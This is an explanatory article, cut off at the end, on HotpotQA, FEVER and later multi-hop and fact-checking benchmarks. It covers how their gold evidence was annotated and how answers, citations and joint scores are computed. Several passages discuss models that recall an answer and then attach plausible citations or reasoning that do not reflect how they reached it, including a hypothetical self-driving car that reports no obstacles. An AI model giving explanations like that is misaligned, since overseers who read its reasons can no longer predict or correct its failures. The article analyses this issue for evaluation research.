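# HotpotQA, FEVER and related benchmarks as tests of whether a model reasons from the right evidence

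## What does it mean for an answer to rest on the right facts?

HotpotQA and FEVER are two large benchmarks for language models, both from 2018. Each item in HotpotQA is a question about facts in Wikipedia, and each item in FEVER is a short claim that a model must check against Wikipedia. Both benchmarks list the correct answer, or the verdict that a claim is true or false, along with the sentences that human annotators marked as justifying it. Researchers call these sentences gold evidence or, in HotpotQA, supporting facts.

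Researchers can use this record to check a model's evidence as well as its answer. They can ask the model which sentences its answer rests on and compare its choice with the annotators' choice. Whether a good match is a sign that the model reasoned from those sentences depends a good deal on what "rests on" means.

### Questions and claims that come with evidence

Yang, Qi and colleagues (2018) built *HotpotQA* to test multi-hop question answering. A hop is one step of reasoning that uses one piece of evidence, and a multi-hop question is meant to need at least two hops. In many older collections, a reader can find the answer by matching the question with a single sentence. A multi-hop question should prevent this, because the reader has to learn something in one place to know what to look for in another.

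Mavi, Jangra and Jatowt (2022), in *A Survey on Multi-hop Question Answering and Generation*, define the task formally. A model receives a question $q$ and a set $C$ of contexts, which may be sentences, paragraphs or whole documents. It should return the answer $a$ if $C has a subset $P$, with more than one member, which entails that $a$ answers $q$. Otherwise, it should report that the question has no answer. This definition specifies the correct output for each input but not how the model should reach it. A question can also satisfy the definition when one context is enough to answer it, because that context still proves the answer when $P$ includes a second one.

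Researchers also don't agree on how big a hop is. Mavi and colleagues note that it can be a move between documents in one dataset and between sections of a long document in another. *Hop, Skip, and Overthink* (2025) counts hops by the number of distinct documents a model draws on, however much it takes from each.

Claim verification is a neighbouring task. *FEVER* (Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues, 2018) has a model search Wikipedia for evidence about a claim and return one of three verdicts: Supported, Refuted, or Not Enough Info (NEI) if the evidence does neither. For the first two, the model must also return the sentences that justify its verdict. Some claims need several hops. To confirm that the Rodney King riots took place in the most populous county in the USA, a reader needs one page that places the riots in Los Angeles County and another that gives the county's population rank. A claim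 also offers less guidance than a question, because the decisive fact may concern something the claim doesn't mention. In Thorne and colleagues' example, a sentence about the islands of Hawaii refutes the claim that Fiji's largest island is Kauai.

### One question, sentence by sentence

An example from HotpotQA asks for the former band of the Mother Love Bone member who died just before the release of "Apple". Two Wikipedia paragraphs settle it. In paraphrase, the one about the album *Return to Olympus* runs:

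1. *Return to Olympus* is the sole album of the rock band Malfunkshun.
2. It came out after the band had split up and after the lead singer, Andrew Wood (later of Mother Love Bone), had died of an overdose in 1990.
3. Stone Gossard of Pearl Jam put the songs together and issued the album on his own label.

The one about Mother Love Bone runs:

4. Mother Love Bone was an American rock band that started in Seattle in 1987.
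5. The band lasted until 1990.
6. The frontman, Andrew Wood, did much to bring the group to the top of the Seattle scene.
7. Wood died days before the band's first album, "Apple", was due out.
8. The album appeared some months later.

The answer is Malfunkshun, and the supporting facts are sentences 1, 2, 4, 6 and 7. In one of HotpotQA's two test settings, the model receives these two paragraphs mixed with eight distractors, which are passages not needed for the answer. Yang and colleagues chose distractors whose wording resembles the question's.

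A reader might start with "Apple". Sentence 7 connects that album with the death of someone called Wood, sentence 6 gives his full name, and sentence 4 names the group. This first hop identifies Andrew Wood, whom Yang and colleagues call a bridge entity, meaning one the reader must identify before making the next hop. The reader then looks for Wood elsewhere, finds him in sentence 2 as lead singer of "the band", and returns to sentence 1 for that band's name. Only sentence 2 links Wood to Malfunkshun.

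### Four properties that can come apart

Suppose a model answers "Malfunkshun" and cites some sentences as evidence. We can ask whether the answer is correct, whether the cited sentences match the gold evidence (evidence agreement), whether they would be enough to justify the answer to a reader who had nothing else (sufficiency), and whether the model used them to reach the answer.

Correctness and evidence agreement are easy to score, since both come down to comparing a model's output with the annotators' record. The usual measures for answers come from *SQuAD* (2016), an earlier question-answering dataset. Exact match is 1 if the model's answer and the gold answer are the same once punctuation and articles are out of the way, and 0 otherwise. F1 gives partial credit. Precision $P$ is the share of the model's words that also occur in the gold answer, recall $R$ is the share of the gold answer's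 words that the model produced, and

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R},$$

with $F_1 = 0$ if there is no overlap at all. A model that answers "the band Malfunkshun" gets 0 for exact match, although nobody would call it wrong. Its precision is 1/2, its recall 1 and its F1 0.67.

The same measures work for evidence, with sentences in place of words. (HotpotQA's joint F1 and the FEVER score go further and take answer and evidence together.) Here is how four possible citations for "Malfunkshun" come out:

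| Cited sentences | Precision | Recall | F1 | Enough to justify the answer? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 4, 6, 7 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | Yes |
| 1, 4, 6, 7 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.89 | No, nothing links Wood to Malfunkshun |
| 1 to 8 | 0.63 | 1.00 | 0.77 | Yes |
| 1, 2, 7 | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.75 | Yes, if the reader sees the paragraph titles |

The citation without sentence 2 has the second-best score but is the only one that fails to justify the answer. F1 gives every sentence the same weight, even though an argument can depend on a single one. Sentence 4, by contrast, adds little beyond the group's name, which is already in the paragraph title. To judge whether the cited sentences are sufficient, someone has to read them and think about what follows from them. For FEVER, Thorne and colleagues told annotators to imagine having only the selected sentences and to ask whether these gave strong reason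 to believe or reject the claim.

Correctness is only loosely tied to the other properties. A model may cite all five supporting facts and still answer "Mother Love Bone" because it confused the later band with the earlier one. Or it may take Stone Gossard for the dead musician, answer "Pearl Jam" and cite sentence 3. That answer is wrong, and the citation misses the gold evidence and doesn't justify the answer, but the model did use the sentence it cited, and anyone who checked the citation could see the mistake. *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) presents a method for tracing a model's statement to the parts of its input that caused it. The paper gives misreadings as a reason to look for causes as well as support, because a search for text that supports the statement might find nothing. An answer can also have every property except correctness. If someone edited sentence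 1 to name a different band, a careful model would answer with that band and the text would fully justify it, but the answer key would mark it wrong.

These benchmarks have the most trouble with a model that remembers the answer. *GRASP* (2026) points out that HotpotQA's answers come from widely circulated Wikipedia knowledge that current models have largely memorised. Such a model could read the question, recall "Malfunkshun" from its training, and only then search the ten paragraphs for sentences that fit. It might well return sentences 1, 2, 4, 6 and 7. The answer would then be correct, the agreement perfect and the evidence sufficient, even though the model did not use that evidence to reach the answer.

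Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, call this post-rationalization. (RAG, or retrieval-augmented generation, means fetching documents and having a model answer with their help.) In their example, a model answers that Berlin is the capital of Germany and cites a document containing that sentence. The model may have taken the fact from the document, or it may have already known the fact and looked for a passage that agreed. The output is the same in both cases, so it can't show which happened. Wallat and colleagues call a citation faithful only if the document supports the statement and also had a causal effect on it. The "Pearl Jam" citation would fail that standard for lack of support. For cases like that one, it is clearer to treat support and causal effect separately, and to call cited evidence faithful if it reflects what produced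 the answer, even if it doesn't support the answer.

A model can also use only part of the evidence. It might read Wood's name in sentence 7 and then supply Malfunkshun from memory, so that only the first hop rests on the text.

Worledge, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models*, make a related distinction between sources that corroborate a statement and sources that contributed to a model's producing it. By contributing sources they mean training data, but their point that corroboration does not depend on the model also applies here. If a second model also answered "Malfunkshun", the same five sentences would support the answer equally well, however either model reached it. Gold evidence is corroborating evidence in this sense. Annotators marked it before most of the models now scored against it existed.

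### Plausible and faithful explanations

A citation is a small explanation of an answer. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish between the plausibility and faithfulness of explanations. An explanation is plausible to the extent that it convinces people, and faithful to the extent that it accurately reflects the reasoning behind the model's output. In their example, a judge sees a program's prediction about whether an offender will reoffend, along with an explanation, and believes the explanation gives the program's real reasons. Jacovi and Goldberg suggest that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case here, since an obviously bad one would at least have put the judge on guard.

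The distinction also applies to stated reasoning, the steps a model writes out before or alongside its answer. Suppose a model writes that Wood died just before "Apple" came out, that Wood had earlier sung with Malfunkshun, and that the answer is therefore Malfunkshun. The argument is sound however the model arrived at it. Such text can lay out a valid path to the answer without matching the computation the model performed (*State over Tokens*, 2025).

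Jacovi and Goldberg argue that a test of faithfulness should rely neither on human judgements of an explanation's quality nor on gold labels that humans provide. People cannot tell by looking whether an explanation is faithful, because if they understood the model that well, they would not need the explanation. Gold labels bring in people's ideas of what the model should have done. Yang and colleagues had presented comparison with HotpotQA's supporting facts as a way to test a model's explainability, but in Jacovi and Goldberg's terms, that comparison measures plausibility. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019) likewise hold in *ERASER* that agreement with human-marked evidence does not establish that the model relied on the marked text. Their benchmark combines several datasets with such evidence, including FEVER.

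Evidence agreement still has some value, since a model that picks the right five sentences out of ten paragraphs can evidently find the evidence. But the answer may not have come from those sentences, and the system's design may give no reason to think it did. In the model that Yang and colleagues built for their first tests, one component produces the answer while a separate classifier estimates the probability that each sentence is a supporting fact. The two train together and share their lower layers, which may encourage the answer to depend on the selected sentences but does not guarantee it.

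For someone who only wants to know whether "Malfunkshun" is right, it matters little whether the model consulted the five sentences, because they prove the answer either way. It matters more to an overseer who cannot check every answer independently and reads the model's reasons to predict when it will be reliable. A model that really works from the paragraphs should cope with a band it has never come across and change its answer when the text changes, whereas a model that recalls answers and attaches citations afterwards may do neither. Its output on the Malfunkshun question does not reveal this. Unfaithful reasons also make repairs harder. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives the hypothetical example of a self-driving car whose vision system registers a cyclist but classifies it as a static sign, while the written reasoning reports no obstacles.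 Engineers who believe the report will look for the wrong fault.

An explanation that is merely plausible can help people by accident. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a program that highlights random content words from its input when its output is correct, and random punctuation marks when it is not. People would make better decisions with this program because sensible-looking highlights would accompany correct outputs. But they would still not know how the program reached its outputs, and they could not foresee when the pattern might break.

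Faithful reasons, however, may not be enough for an overseer. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, argue that one must show separately that the person or program reading the reasons can detect the problem. A model could truthfully report the steps that took it from Stone Gossard to Pearl Jam, and a reader without the two paragraphs might still accept the answer.

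## How were the supporting facts chosen?

In HotpotQA, the five sentences supporting the answer "Malfunkshun" count as gold evidence because a crowd worker marked them. That worker had two paragraphs to look at, had just written the question and already knew the answer. FEVER's annotators started from a finished claim and had to find evidence for or against it. For some later datasets, a program selected the sentences, or the evidence was in place before anyone wrote the question. These details affect what we can learn from a match with the gold evidence.

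### HotpotQA starts with a pair of paragraphs

Yang and colleagues first tried giving workers arbitrary sets of paragraphs, but found that most sets didn't allow a meaningful multi-hop question. So they used Wikipedia's hyperlinks to find related paragraphs. From a copy of English Wikipedia dated 1 October 2017, they built a directed graph in which an edge $(a, b)$ means that the first paragraph of article $a$ links to article $b$. Such a link usually implies that the two subjects are related, and first paragraphs tend to contain many facts that workers could ask about.

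The subject of $b$ can usually serve as the bridge entity, as Thom Yorke does in a question about the birth date of Radiohead's singer and songwriter. Some pages work poorly, however, because many articles link to countries without having much in common with them, and workers find it hard to write multi-hop questions about something as technical as the IPv4 protocol. Yang and colleagues therefore took 591 categories of popular pages, checked sample pairs from each by hand, and kept the categories that usually allowed a multi-hop question.

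HotpotQA also includes questions that compare two things of the same kind, such as whether Michael Jordan or Kobe Bryant played for more NBA teams. For these, the team compiled 42 lists of similar entities and drew two entries from the same list. Some comparisons can be answered from one paragraph. For example, anyone who reads that Iron Maiden is from the UK can answer "Is Iron Maiden or AC/DC from the UK?" without reading about AC/DC. The team therefore also had workers write some yes/no questions, such as whether the two bands come from the same country. The collection program drew a bridge pair with probability 0.75 and a comparison pair otherwise.

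A worker on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, then saw the pair of paragraphs, wrote a question that needed both, and marked the supporting facts. Yang and colleagues describe these facts both as what the workers "use to answer the question" and as what is "necessary to arrive at the answer". These aren't always the same sentences. Sentence 4 of the Malfunkshun example, for instance, is useful but not necessary. Workers could mark sentences only from the two paragraphs, even if another article would have worked just as well. The bonuses Yang and colleagues describe rewarded workers for the number of examples they produced.

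To see how consistently people mark evidence, Yang and colleagues gave 1,000 of the examples to at least three more workers each. The original worker's answer agreed well with the closest of the new ones (an F1 of 91.4), but the answer and supporting facts both matched exactly in only 52.3% of cases. They suggest that choosing supporting facts is more subjective than answering. They also say the supporting facts are of high quality, because the workers chose exactly the sentences needed in the five examples printed to show the types of reasoning. The comparison of 1,000 examples is better evidence because it is much larger.

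### Easy, medium and hard questions

Some of the 112,779 examples in the finished dataset need only one paragraph, and Yang and colleagues tried to separate these out. They read about three to ten questions from each of the most productive workers, who together had written over 70% of the data. If nearly all of a worker's sampled questions needed only one paragraph, they put everything that worker had written into an "easy" set, which came to 18,089 examples. Because they sorted by worker and didn't check every question, some multi-hop questions probably ended up in the easy set and some single-hop questions outside it.

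Yang and colleagues then trained a question-answering model on part of the remaining examples and tested it on the rest, rotating the parts until it had attempted every question. The model answered 60% correctly and with high confidence, and these 56,814 examples became the "medium" set. The others were labeled "hard". Of these, 15,661 were kept for training and the rest were divided into a development set and two test sets, each with 7,405 examples.

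"Hard" therefore means hard for a model from 2018, not that a question needs more hops. Yang and colleagues checked by hand and judged 93.3% of the medium questions and 92.0% of the development questions to be multi-hop.

They also sorted 100 development and test questions by the reasoning needed:

| What the reader has to do | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Identify a bridge entity, then look up a fact about it | 42% | Which team does the most valuable player of the 2015 Diamond Head Classic play for? |
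| Compare two entities | 27% | Do the bands LostAlone and Guster have equally many members? |
| Find the one entity that has several properties | 15% | Which former Pittsburgh Pirate had the nickname "The Cobra"? |
| Infer a property of one entity from a bridge entity | 6% | In which city is Marine Air Control Group 28? |
| Combine more than two supporting facts in some other way | 2% | Which other towns merged into the ward that gave Yodobashi Camera its name? |
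| Read a single paragraph | 6% | |
| Nothing, because the question has no answer in the text | 2% | |

With a sample of 100, the larger shares could easily be off by several percentage points. Still, the table shows that the same kind of label covers quite different kinds of reasoning. For the basketball player, a reader must finish the first hop before starting the second. For the two bands, or for "The Cobra", a reader can start with either paragraph and combine the results at the end. In both cases, HotpotQA records a flat list of sentences, without their order or the step each one belongs to.

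*Locate Then Ask* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2022) shows what such an order would look like for the Marine Corps question. The first step uses a sentence placing the unit at Cherry Point air station, and the second uses one placing Cherry Point in Havelock. In the paper's example, an earlier system that split the question without looking at the sentences produced a useless first sub-question and then a wrong answer. The unordered list of supporting facts would have been the same whether the split was good or bad.

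### Ten paragraphs or all of Wikipedia

HotpotQA's distractor setting presents two gold paragraphs and eight distractors in random order. Yang and colleagues found the distractors by using the question as a query in a tf-idf search, which ranks paragraphs by the words and word pairs they share with the query and gives more weight to rare ones. They did this after the workers had marked the supporting facts, so none of those facts could come from a distractor.

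In the other setting, called full-wiki, the model has to search the first paragraphs of all of Wikipedia's more than five million articles. The two settings use different test questions because the ten paragraphs in the distractor setting would otherwise reveal where to look.

The change in setting matters most for bridge questions. Between the two settings, the answer F1 of Yang and colleagues' model fell from 59.1 to 30.4 on bridge questions but only from 55.1 to 50.7 on comparison questions. A search can usually find both pages for a comparison question directly because the question names both entities, whereas a bridge question leaves out the name of the entity that links the two pages.

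A wrong answer in the full-wiki setting may therefore come from a failed search or from poor reasoning over the right text. *THOR* (2026) describes HotpotQA's supporting facts as useful for telling these apart. If the facts are missing from the retrieved text, the search failed. If they are present and the answer is still wrong, the error came after retrieval.

### FEVER starts with a sentence

Thorne and colleagues had annotators write claims and check them in two separate stages. An annotator writing claims started with a random sentence from the introduction of one of about 50,000 popular Wikipedia pages. Each claim had to state a single piece of information about the page's subject. Claims that only reworded the sentence would have been trivial to check, while claims that drew freely on general knowledge might have had no support in Wikipedia. As a compromise, annotators also saw the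 opening sentence of every page that the source sentence linked to. For example, an annotator could combine a sentence about India's neighbours with the opening of the page on China to write that India borders the world's most populous country.

The annotators then altered their claims. They could rephrase or negate a claim, replace part of it with something similar or dissimilar, or make it more specific or more general. "Barack Obama toured the UK" could become a claim that he visited France, that he had never been to the UK, or that he made a state visit to London. Some changes made a true claim false, and others made it impossible to check. Most annotators found it difficult to negate a claim other than by adding "not", so Thorne and colleagues had the interface highlight that word to discourage its use.

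When checking a claim, annotators knew which page it came from but not which sentence. They saw the introductions of that page and of the pages it linked to, and could add any other page. If they chose Supported or Refuted, they had to record the sentences that justified the verdict; NEI claims have no recorded evidence. The guidelines advised them to spend no more than two or three minutes on a claim and to add as few supplementary sentences as possible. Where several entries would do equally well, as in a list of an actor's films, they were to select only the first. As a result, the gold evidence does not include everything relevant.

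HotpotQA gives its supporting facts as a flat list, while FEVER groups the gold evidence for a claim into alternative sets, each enough to justify the verdict by itself. When a set contains several sentences, they are all needed. *A Review on Fact Extraction and Verification* (Bekoulis, Papagiannopoulou and Deligiannis, 2020) gives the example of a claim that Claire Danes is married to an English actor. One sentence names her husband as Hugh Dancy and a sentence on another page describes him as English, so the verdict needs both. By contrast, a single sentence about American comic books is enough to refute the claim that the superhero Rogue appears in Canadian ones.

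In all, the annotators labelled 185,445 claims: 93,367 as Supported, 43,107 as Refuted and 48,971 as NEI. To measure how far they agreed, Thorne and colleagues had five people label each of 7,506 claims and calculated Fleiss' kappa,

$$\kappa = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e},$$

where $P_o$ is the share of pairs of annotators who agree and $P_e$ is the share one would expect by chance. A value of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance. FEVER's value is 0.6841. If the three verdicts were equally common, $P_e$ would be 1/3 and this kappa would mean that two annotators agreed about 79% of the time.

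This kappa measures agreement only on the verdicts, and two people who both choose Supported can mark different sentences as evidence. When Thorne and colleagues checked 227 examples, they found 91.2% correct in both verdict and evidence. Only four had the wrong verdict. In most of the faulty examples, the verdict was right but the marked sentences weren't enough to justify it. So FEVER's verdicts seem somewhat more reliable than its evidence.

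### Most FEVER claims need one sentence

Only 16.82% of FEVER's claims require combining multiple sentences, and only 12.15% require sentences from multiple pages, so FEVER is mostly not a multi-hop test. A model could do well overall while failing every claim like the one about Claire Danes.

This is probably because of how the annotators wrote the claims. Each claim started from a single sentence and had to contain a single piece of information, so one sentence was often enough to settle it. Lin, Lin and colleagues (2024) give some support for this explanation in *CFEVER*. They followed the same procedure with Chinese Wikipedia and different annotators, wrote 30,012 claims, and again found that between 87% and 89% of those with evidence needed only one page.

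The annotations in both HotpotQA and FEVER identify the relevant text but don't record what a reader should take from each sentence or how one step of reasoning leads to the next.

### What later datasets add

Ho, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Constructing A Multi-hop QA Dataset for Comprehensive Evaluation of Reasoning Steps*, argue that picking out supporting sentences can't test reasoning because it is only a yes-or-no classification of each sentence. Their dataset, 2WikiMultiHopQA, adds a short formal statement of each fact. *MuSiQue* (Trivedi, Balasubramanian and colleagues, 2021) breaks each question into sub-questions. *HoVer* (Jiang, Bordia and colleagues, 2020) increases the number of articles needed to check a claim. *Fact or Fiction* (Wadden, Lin and colleagues, 2020) introduces SciFact, a dataset that checks claims against scientific abstracts, and *FEVEROUS* (Aly, Guo and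 colleagues, 2021) includes tables as evidence for claims.

| Dataset | Size | What it records | What this lets a checker test |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 112,779 questions | A list of sentences from two paragraphs | Whether the model finds the marked sentences |
| FEVER | 185,445 claims | A verdict and alternative sets of sentences | Whether the model finds one complete set |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | 192,606 questions | Sentences and relation triples | Which relation the model takes from the text |
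| MuSiQue | 24,814 answerable questions | A graph of sub-questions, each with an answer and a paragraph | At which hop the model goes wrong |
| HoVer | 26,171 claims | Sentences from two, three or four articles | Whether the model copes with longer chains of evidence |
| SciFact | 1,409 claims | A verdict on each abstract, with minimal sets of sentences | Whether the model judges each source by what it contains |
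| FEVEROUS | 87,026 claims | Sentences and individual table cells | Which values the model takes from a table |

### Relations and sub-questions

One question in 2WikiMultiHopQA asks for the paternal grandfather of John Cecil, 7th Earl of Exeter. A supporting sentence names his parents, the 6th Earl and Elizabeth Brownlow, and says that she was the daughter of Sir John Brownlow. A model that cites this sentence might have used any of these family relations. The dataset also records two triples of subject, relation and object: (7th Earl, father, 6th Earl) and (6th Earl, father, 5th Earl). If a model must also write out triples, a checker can see whether it followed the father or the mother. The triples omit the last step, which is that a father's father is a paternal grandfather.

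Ho and colleagues took the triples from Wikidata, a database of facts connected to Wikipedia, and had a program generate the questions from templates. For a bridge question, the program followed one relation from a starting entity to a bridge entity and another from there to the answer. It accepted the result only if the starting entity's paragraph mentioned the bridge entity but not the answer, and the bridge entity's paragraph mentioned the answer.

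The program chose the supporting sentences without human annotation, taking the first sentence in the relevant article that contained the object's name. That sentence may not state the relationship in the triple. Wikidata lists Hrant Dink as Rakel Dink's spouse, for example, but the first sentence to mention his name only describes her as head of the Hrant Dink Foundation. Ho and colleagues checked 100 training examples by hand and found eight in which the text didn't match the triple.

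Triples were much harder to produce than sentence labels. On the test set, Ho and colleagues' model scored an F1 of 65.3 for sentences and 14.9 for triples. In a sample of 100 questions, even the best-matching human annotations scored only 78.8 for triples, compared with 93.8 for sentences. Ho and colleagues suspect the main reason is that Wikidata may have several names for one person, while the answer key accepts only one. A triple may therefore be marked wrong because of the name it uses, even when the reasoning is correct.

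Trivedi and colleagues worked in the opposite direction from HotpotQA's crowd workers, who began with two paragraphs and made up a question about them. They began with single-hop questions from five existing datasets, each already paired with an answer and a paragraph. Two questions could go together if the answer to one was a named entity that appeared in the other. Workers then wrote the combined question in natural English. One of the results asks which currency people use in the place where Billy Giles died, and it breaks down as follows:

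1. Where did Billy Giles die? (Belfast)
2. Which part of the UK is Belfast in? (Northern Ireland)
3. What is the currency there? (pound sterling)

The sub-questions are the nodes $q_i$ of a directed graph without loops, and an edge $(q_j, q_i)$ means that $q_i$ depends on the answer to $q_j$. The graph for the Giles question is a simple chain. In other graphs, two branches of separate sub-questions meet at a later one that depends on the answers from both. Trivedi and colleagues also filtered out many combinations in which a model could skip a sub-question.

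A model that wrongly places Giles's death in London would still answer "pound sterling". Comparing the model's intermediate answers with the recorded ones catches this mistake, which scoring only the final answer would miss. *Hop, Skip, and Overthink* reports the hops at which four models made reasoning errors on MuSiQue. Trivedi and colleagues used their own dataset and 2WikiMultiHopQA to test a system that answers one sub-question at a time. They couldn't test it on HotpotQA because that dataset has no sub-questions or intermediate answers to train the system on.

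MuSiQue also uses its record of intermediate answers to make an unanswerable version of every question. For each one, it picks a sub-question and provides a set of paragraphs that never contains that sub-question's answer. This tests whether a model notices that one step is missing. However, MuSiQue's labels give less detail about the text because they mark supporting paragraphs rather than sentences.

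More structured annotations also leave more room for error. *ConRAG* (2026) found that 312 of 2,066 MuSiQue questions (15%) and 95 of 6,785 2WikiMultiHopQA questions (1.4%) had at least one link that no gold document supports. This happens, for example, when the bridge entity does not appear properly in both of the documents it should connect. The system tested in the paper scored higher on every measure after the faulty MuSiQue questions were removed, so some of its apparent failures were due to errors in the benchmark.

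### More articles, and where refutation begins

Jiang and colleagues built HoVer on HotpotQA. Workers turned question-answer pairs into claims that needed two articles, then replaced a name in the claim with a description from a further article. One claim mentions the racing driver Patrick Carpentier and the Ford Fusion he drives. The longer version replaces his name with a description, the Rookie of the Year in the 1997 CART season, so the reader also needs an article about that season to identify him. The worker recorded the sentence that supplied the new description, and Jiang and colleagues added it to the supporting facts. The supporting sentences from the original two articles came from HotpotQA, so their quality depends on HotpotQA's marking.

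Replacing names makes the evidence much harder to find by matching words. A tf-idf search that returned 100 articles found all the necessary ones for 80% of two-article claims, 39% of three-article claims and about 15% of four-article claims. With HoVer, we can compare a model's performance on claims that need different numbers of articles. HotpotQA hardly allows this comparison because nearly all its questions use two paragraphs.

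The longer claims were hard to label consistently. Suppose the claim is that Christian Bale starred in a 2010 film by an American director, and the evidence describes his 2010 film by an English director. The evidence seems to contradict part of the claim but doesn't refute it, because Bale could have made another film that year. In a sample of 100 claims, a new annotator's choice among Supported, Refuted and NEI matched the majority only 63% of the time. Jiang and colleagues therefore merged Refuted and NEI into "Not Supported", which raised the match to 90%. The merged labels are more reliable, but they can't be used to test whether a model distinguishes evidence against a claim from a lack of evidence.

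Given a sentence that describes Shakira as a Colombian singer, FEVER and FEVEROUS assign different labels to the claim that she is Canadian. FEVER told annotators to choose NEI (not enough info), because people can have two nationalities. FEVEROUS told annotators to ask themselves whether the claim would mislead them given what they had found, which makes it Refuted. A model that understands the sentence will still mislabel the claim in one of the two datasets unless it has learned that dataset's labeling rule.

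### Abstracts and table cells

For SciFact, Wadden and colleagues took sentences in which one scientific paper cites another and had people with relevant training rewrite them as short claims. The writers did not see the cited paper's abstract, so they couldn't copy its wording. Other annotators then read the abstract and marked every *rationale* in it, a minimal set of sentences from which an expert could reasonably infer the claim. Agreement was fairly high, with a kappa of 0.75 for verdicts and 0.71 for whether a sentence belonged to a rationale.

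Since a SciFact rationale is minimal, every sentence in it should matter, which isn't true of all HotpotQA's supporting facts. But a rationale only has to be enough for an expert. One of Wadden and colleagues' examples only works for a reader who knows that raised levels of the protein troponin are a sign of heart damage. SciFact also isn't much of a multi-hop test, since 1,542 of its 1,645 rationales are single sentences.

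SciFact also gives a separate verdict for each abstract, whereas FEVER gives each claim a single verdict for the whole of Wikipedia. This suits science, where papers disagree. When Wadden and colleagues ran their system on claims about COVID-19, it found abstracts for and against the claim that a pair of antiviral drugs helped. A checker can judge whether the model reported each abstract correctly without deciding which is right. However, no claim in SciFact has evidence on both sides, so the dataset can't test how a model handles a real conflict.

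For FEVEROUS, Aly and colleagues let annotators mark single cells in Wikipedia's tables as evidence, as well as sentences. Each cell came with its row and column headings as context. To support a claim about the film *Red Sundown*, for example, annotators combined two cells naming its writers with a sentence from another page about one writer's pen names. For a claim that a country won the most gold medals, they had to mark the whole column, because a reader can't confirm a maximum from one entry. A checker can then see whether a model compared all the countries or only looked up the one in the claim. On average, a FEVEROUS claim needs 1.4 sentences and 3.3 cells as evidence.

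Annotators had so much evidence to choose from that they often chose differently. Pairs marked identical evidence for only 42% of the claims that Aly and colleagues checked. Their kappa for verdicts was 0.65 overall, but agreement rose to 0.92 where the evidence was identical. Most disagreements about verdicts therefore came from annotators finding different evidence rather than interpreting the same evidence differently.

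FEVEROUS also includes a log of the search terms the annotators typed and the links they followed. The sentence labels in the other datasets contain no such record. A checker can use the log to compare a model's search with the one an annotator used to find the same evidence, though a model that searches differently hasn't necessarily made a mistake.

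## How is a model's cited evidence scored?

A model's citations are often partly right, so a benchmark needs a rule for scoring them. HotpotQA gives partial credit for overlap with the gold evidence and combines it with partial credit for the answer. FEVER gives a correct verdict full credit if the cited sentences include a complete evidence set, and no credit if they include only part of one. Citing a few extra sentences therefore helps a model's score on FEVER but usually not on HotpotQA.

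### HotpotQA's joint scores

Yang and colleagues score the answer and the supporting facts separately, with exact match and F1, and then combine the two. For a single question, let $P_a$ and $R_a$ be the precision and recall of the answer's words, and $P_s$ and $R_s$ those of the cited sentences. Joint precision is the product $P_a P_s$, joint recall is the product $R_a R_s$, and joint F1 is the harmonic mean of these two products:

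$$\text{joint } F_1 = \frac{2\,P_a P_s R_a R_s}{P_a P_s + R_a R_s}.$$

Joint exact match is 1 if the answer and the set of cited sentences both match the record exactly, and 0 otherwise.

In the Malfunkshun question, the supporting facts are sentences 1, 2, 4, 6 and 7. If a model answers "Malfunkshun" and cites sentences 1, 6 and 7, its answer has a precision and recall of 1. All three cited sentences are supporting facts, so $P_s = 1$, but they are only three of the five, so $R_s = 0.6$. Multiplying the answer and evidence scores gives a joint precision of 1 and a joint recall of 0.6, so joint F1 is 1.2/1.6 = 0.75. Joint exact match is 0 because the model did not cite sentences 2 and 4.

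Now suppose the model cites the same sentences but answers "rock band Malfunkshun". The answer is still true, but only one of its three words appears in the gold answer, so $P_a$ and joint precision both fall to 1/3. Joint recall stays at 0.6 and joint F1 drops to about 0.43, which means the two extra words lower joint F1 more than the two missing supporting facts did.

| Answer | Cited sentences | Joint precision | Joint recall | Joint F1 | Joint exact match |
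|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malfunkshun | 1, 2, 4, 6, 7 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1 |
| Malfunkshun | 1, 6, 7 | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0 |
| rock band Malfunkshun | 1, 6, 7 | 0.33 | 0.60 | 0.43 | 0 |
| rock band Malfunkshun | 1 to 8 | 0.21 | 1.00 | 0.34 | 0 |
| Mother Love Bone | 1, 2, 4, 6, 7 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0 |

Because of the multiplication, a model that cites perfect evidence still scores 0 if its answer shares no word with the gold answer, as the last row shows. Joint F1 also weights every gold sentence equally, as evidence F1 does, so the second row scores 0.75 even without sentence 2, the only sentence that links Andrew Wood to Malfunkshun.

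It is easy to mistake joint F1 for the answer F1 times the evidence F1, and Barati, Ghafouri and Minaei-Bidgoli (2026), in *XHotpotQA*, warn against doing so. In the third row, the answer F1 is 0.5 and the evidence F1 is 0.75, which gives a product of 0.375 rather than 0.43. A little algebra shows when the two differ. If none of the four values is zero, joint F1 is higher than the product exactly when

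$$(P_a - R_a)(P_s - R_s) < 0,$$

that is, when the answer has too many words and the citation too few sentences, or the other way round. If both run long, as in the fourth row, joint F1 is the lower of the two (0.34 against 0.38). They are equal whenever the answer is an exact match.

Yang and colleagues calculate all these scores for each question, then average them. If a model gets the answer right and the evidence entirely wrong on one question, and the reverse on another, its average answer F1 and average evidence F1 are both 0.5, but its average joint F1 is 0. A second model that gets everything right on one question and everything wrong on the other has the same answer and evidence averages, but its average joint F1 is 0.5. Readers therefore can't calculate a joint score from the separate averages that a paper reports.

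### The FEVER score

A FEVER claim can have several gold evidence sets, each enough to settle it. Nie, Chen and Bansal (2018), in *Combining Fact Extraction and Verification with Neural Semantic Matching Networks*, express the evidence requirement as containment: the sentences the system returns must include all the annotated ones. Allowing for alternative sets, a system that returns verdict $\hat{y}$ and sentences $\hat{E}$ for a claim with correct verdict $y$ scores a point if

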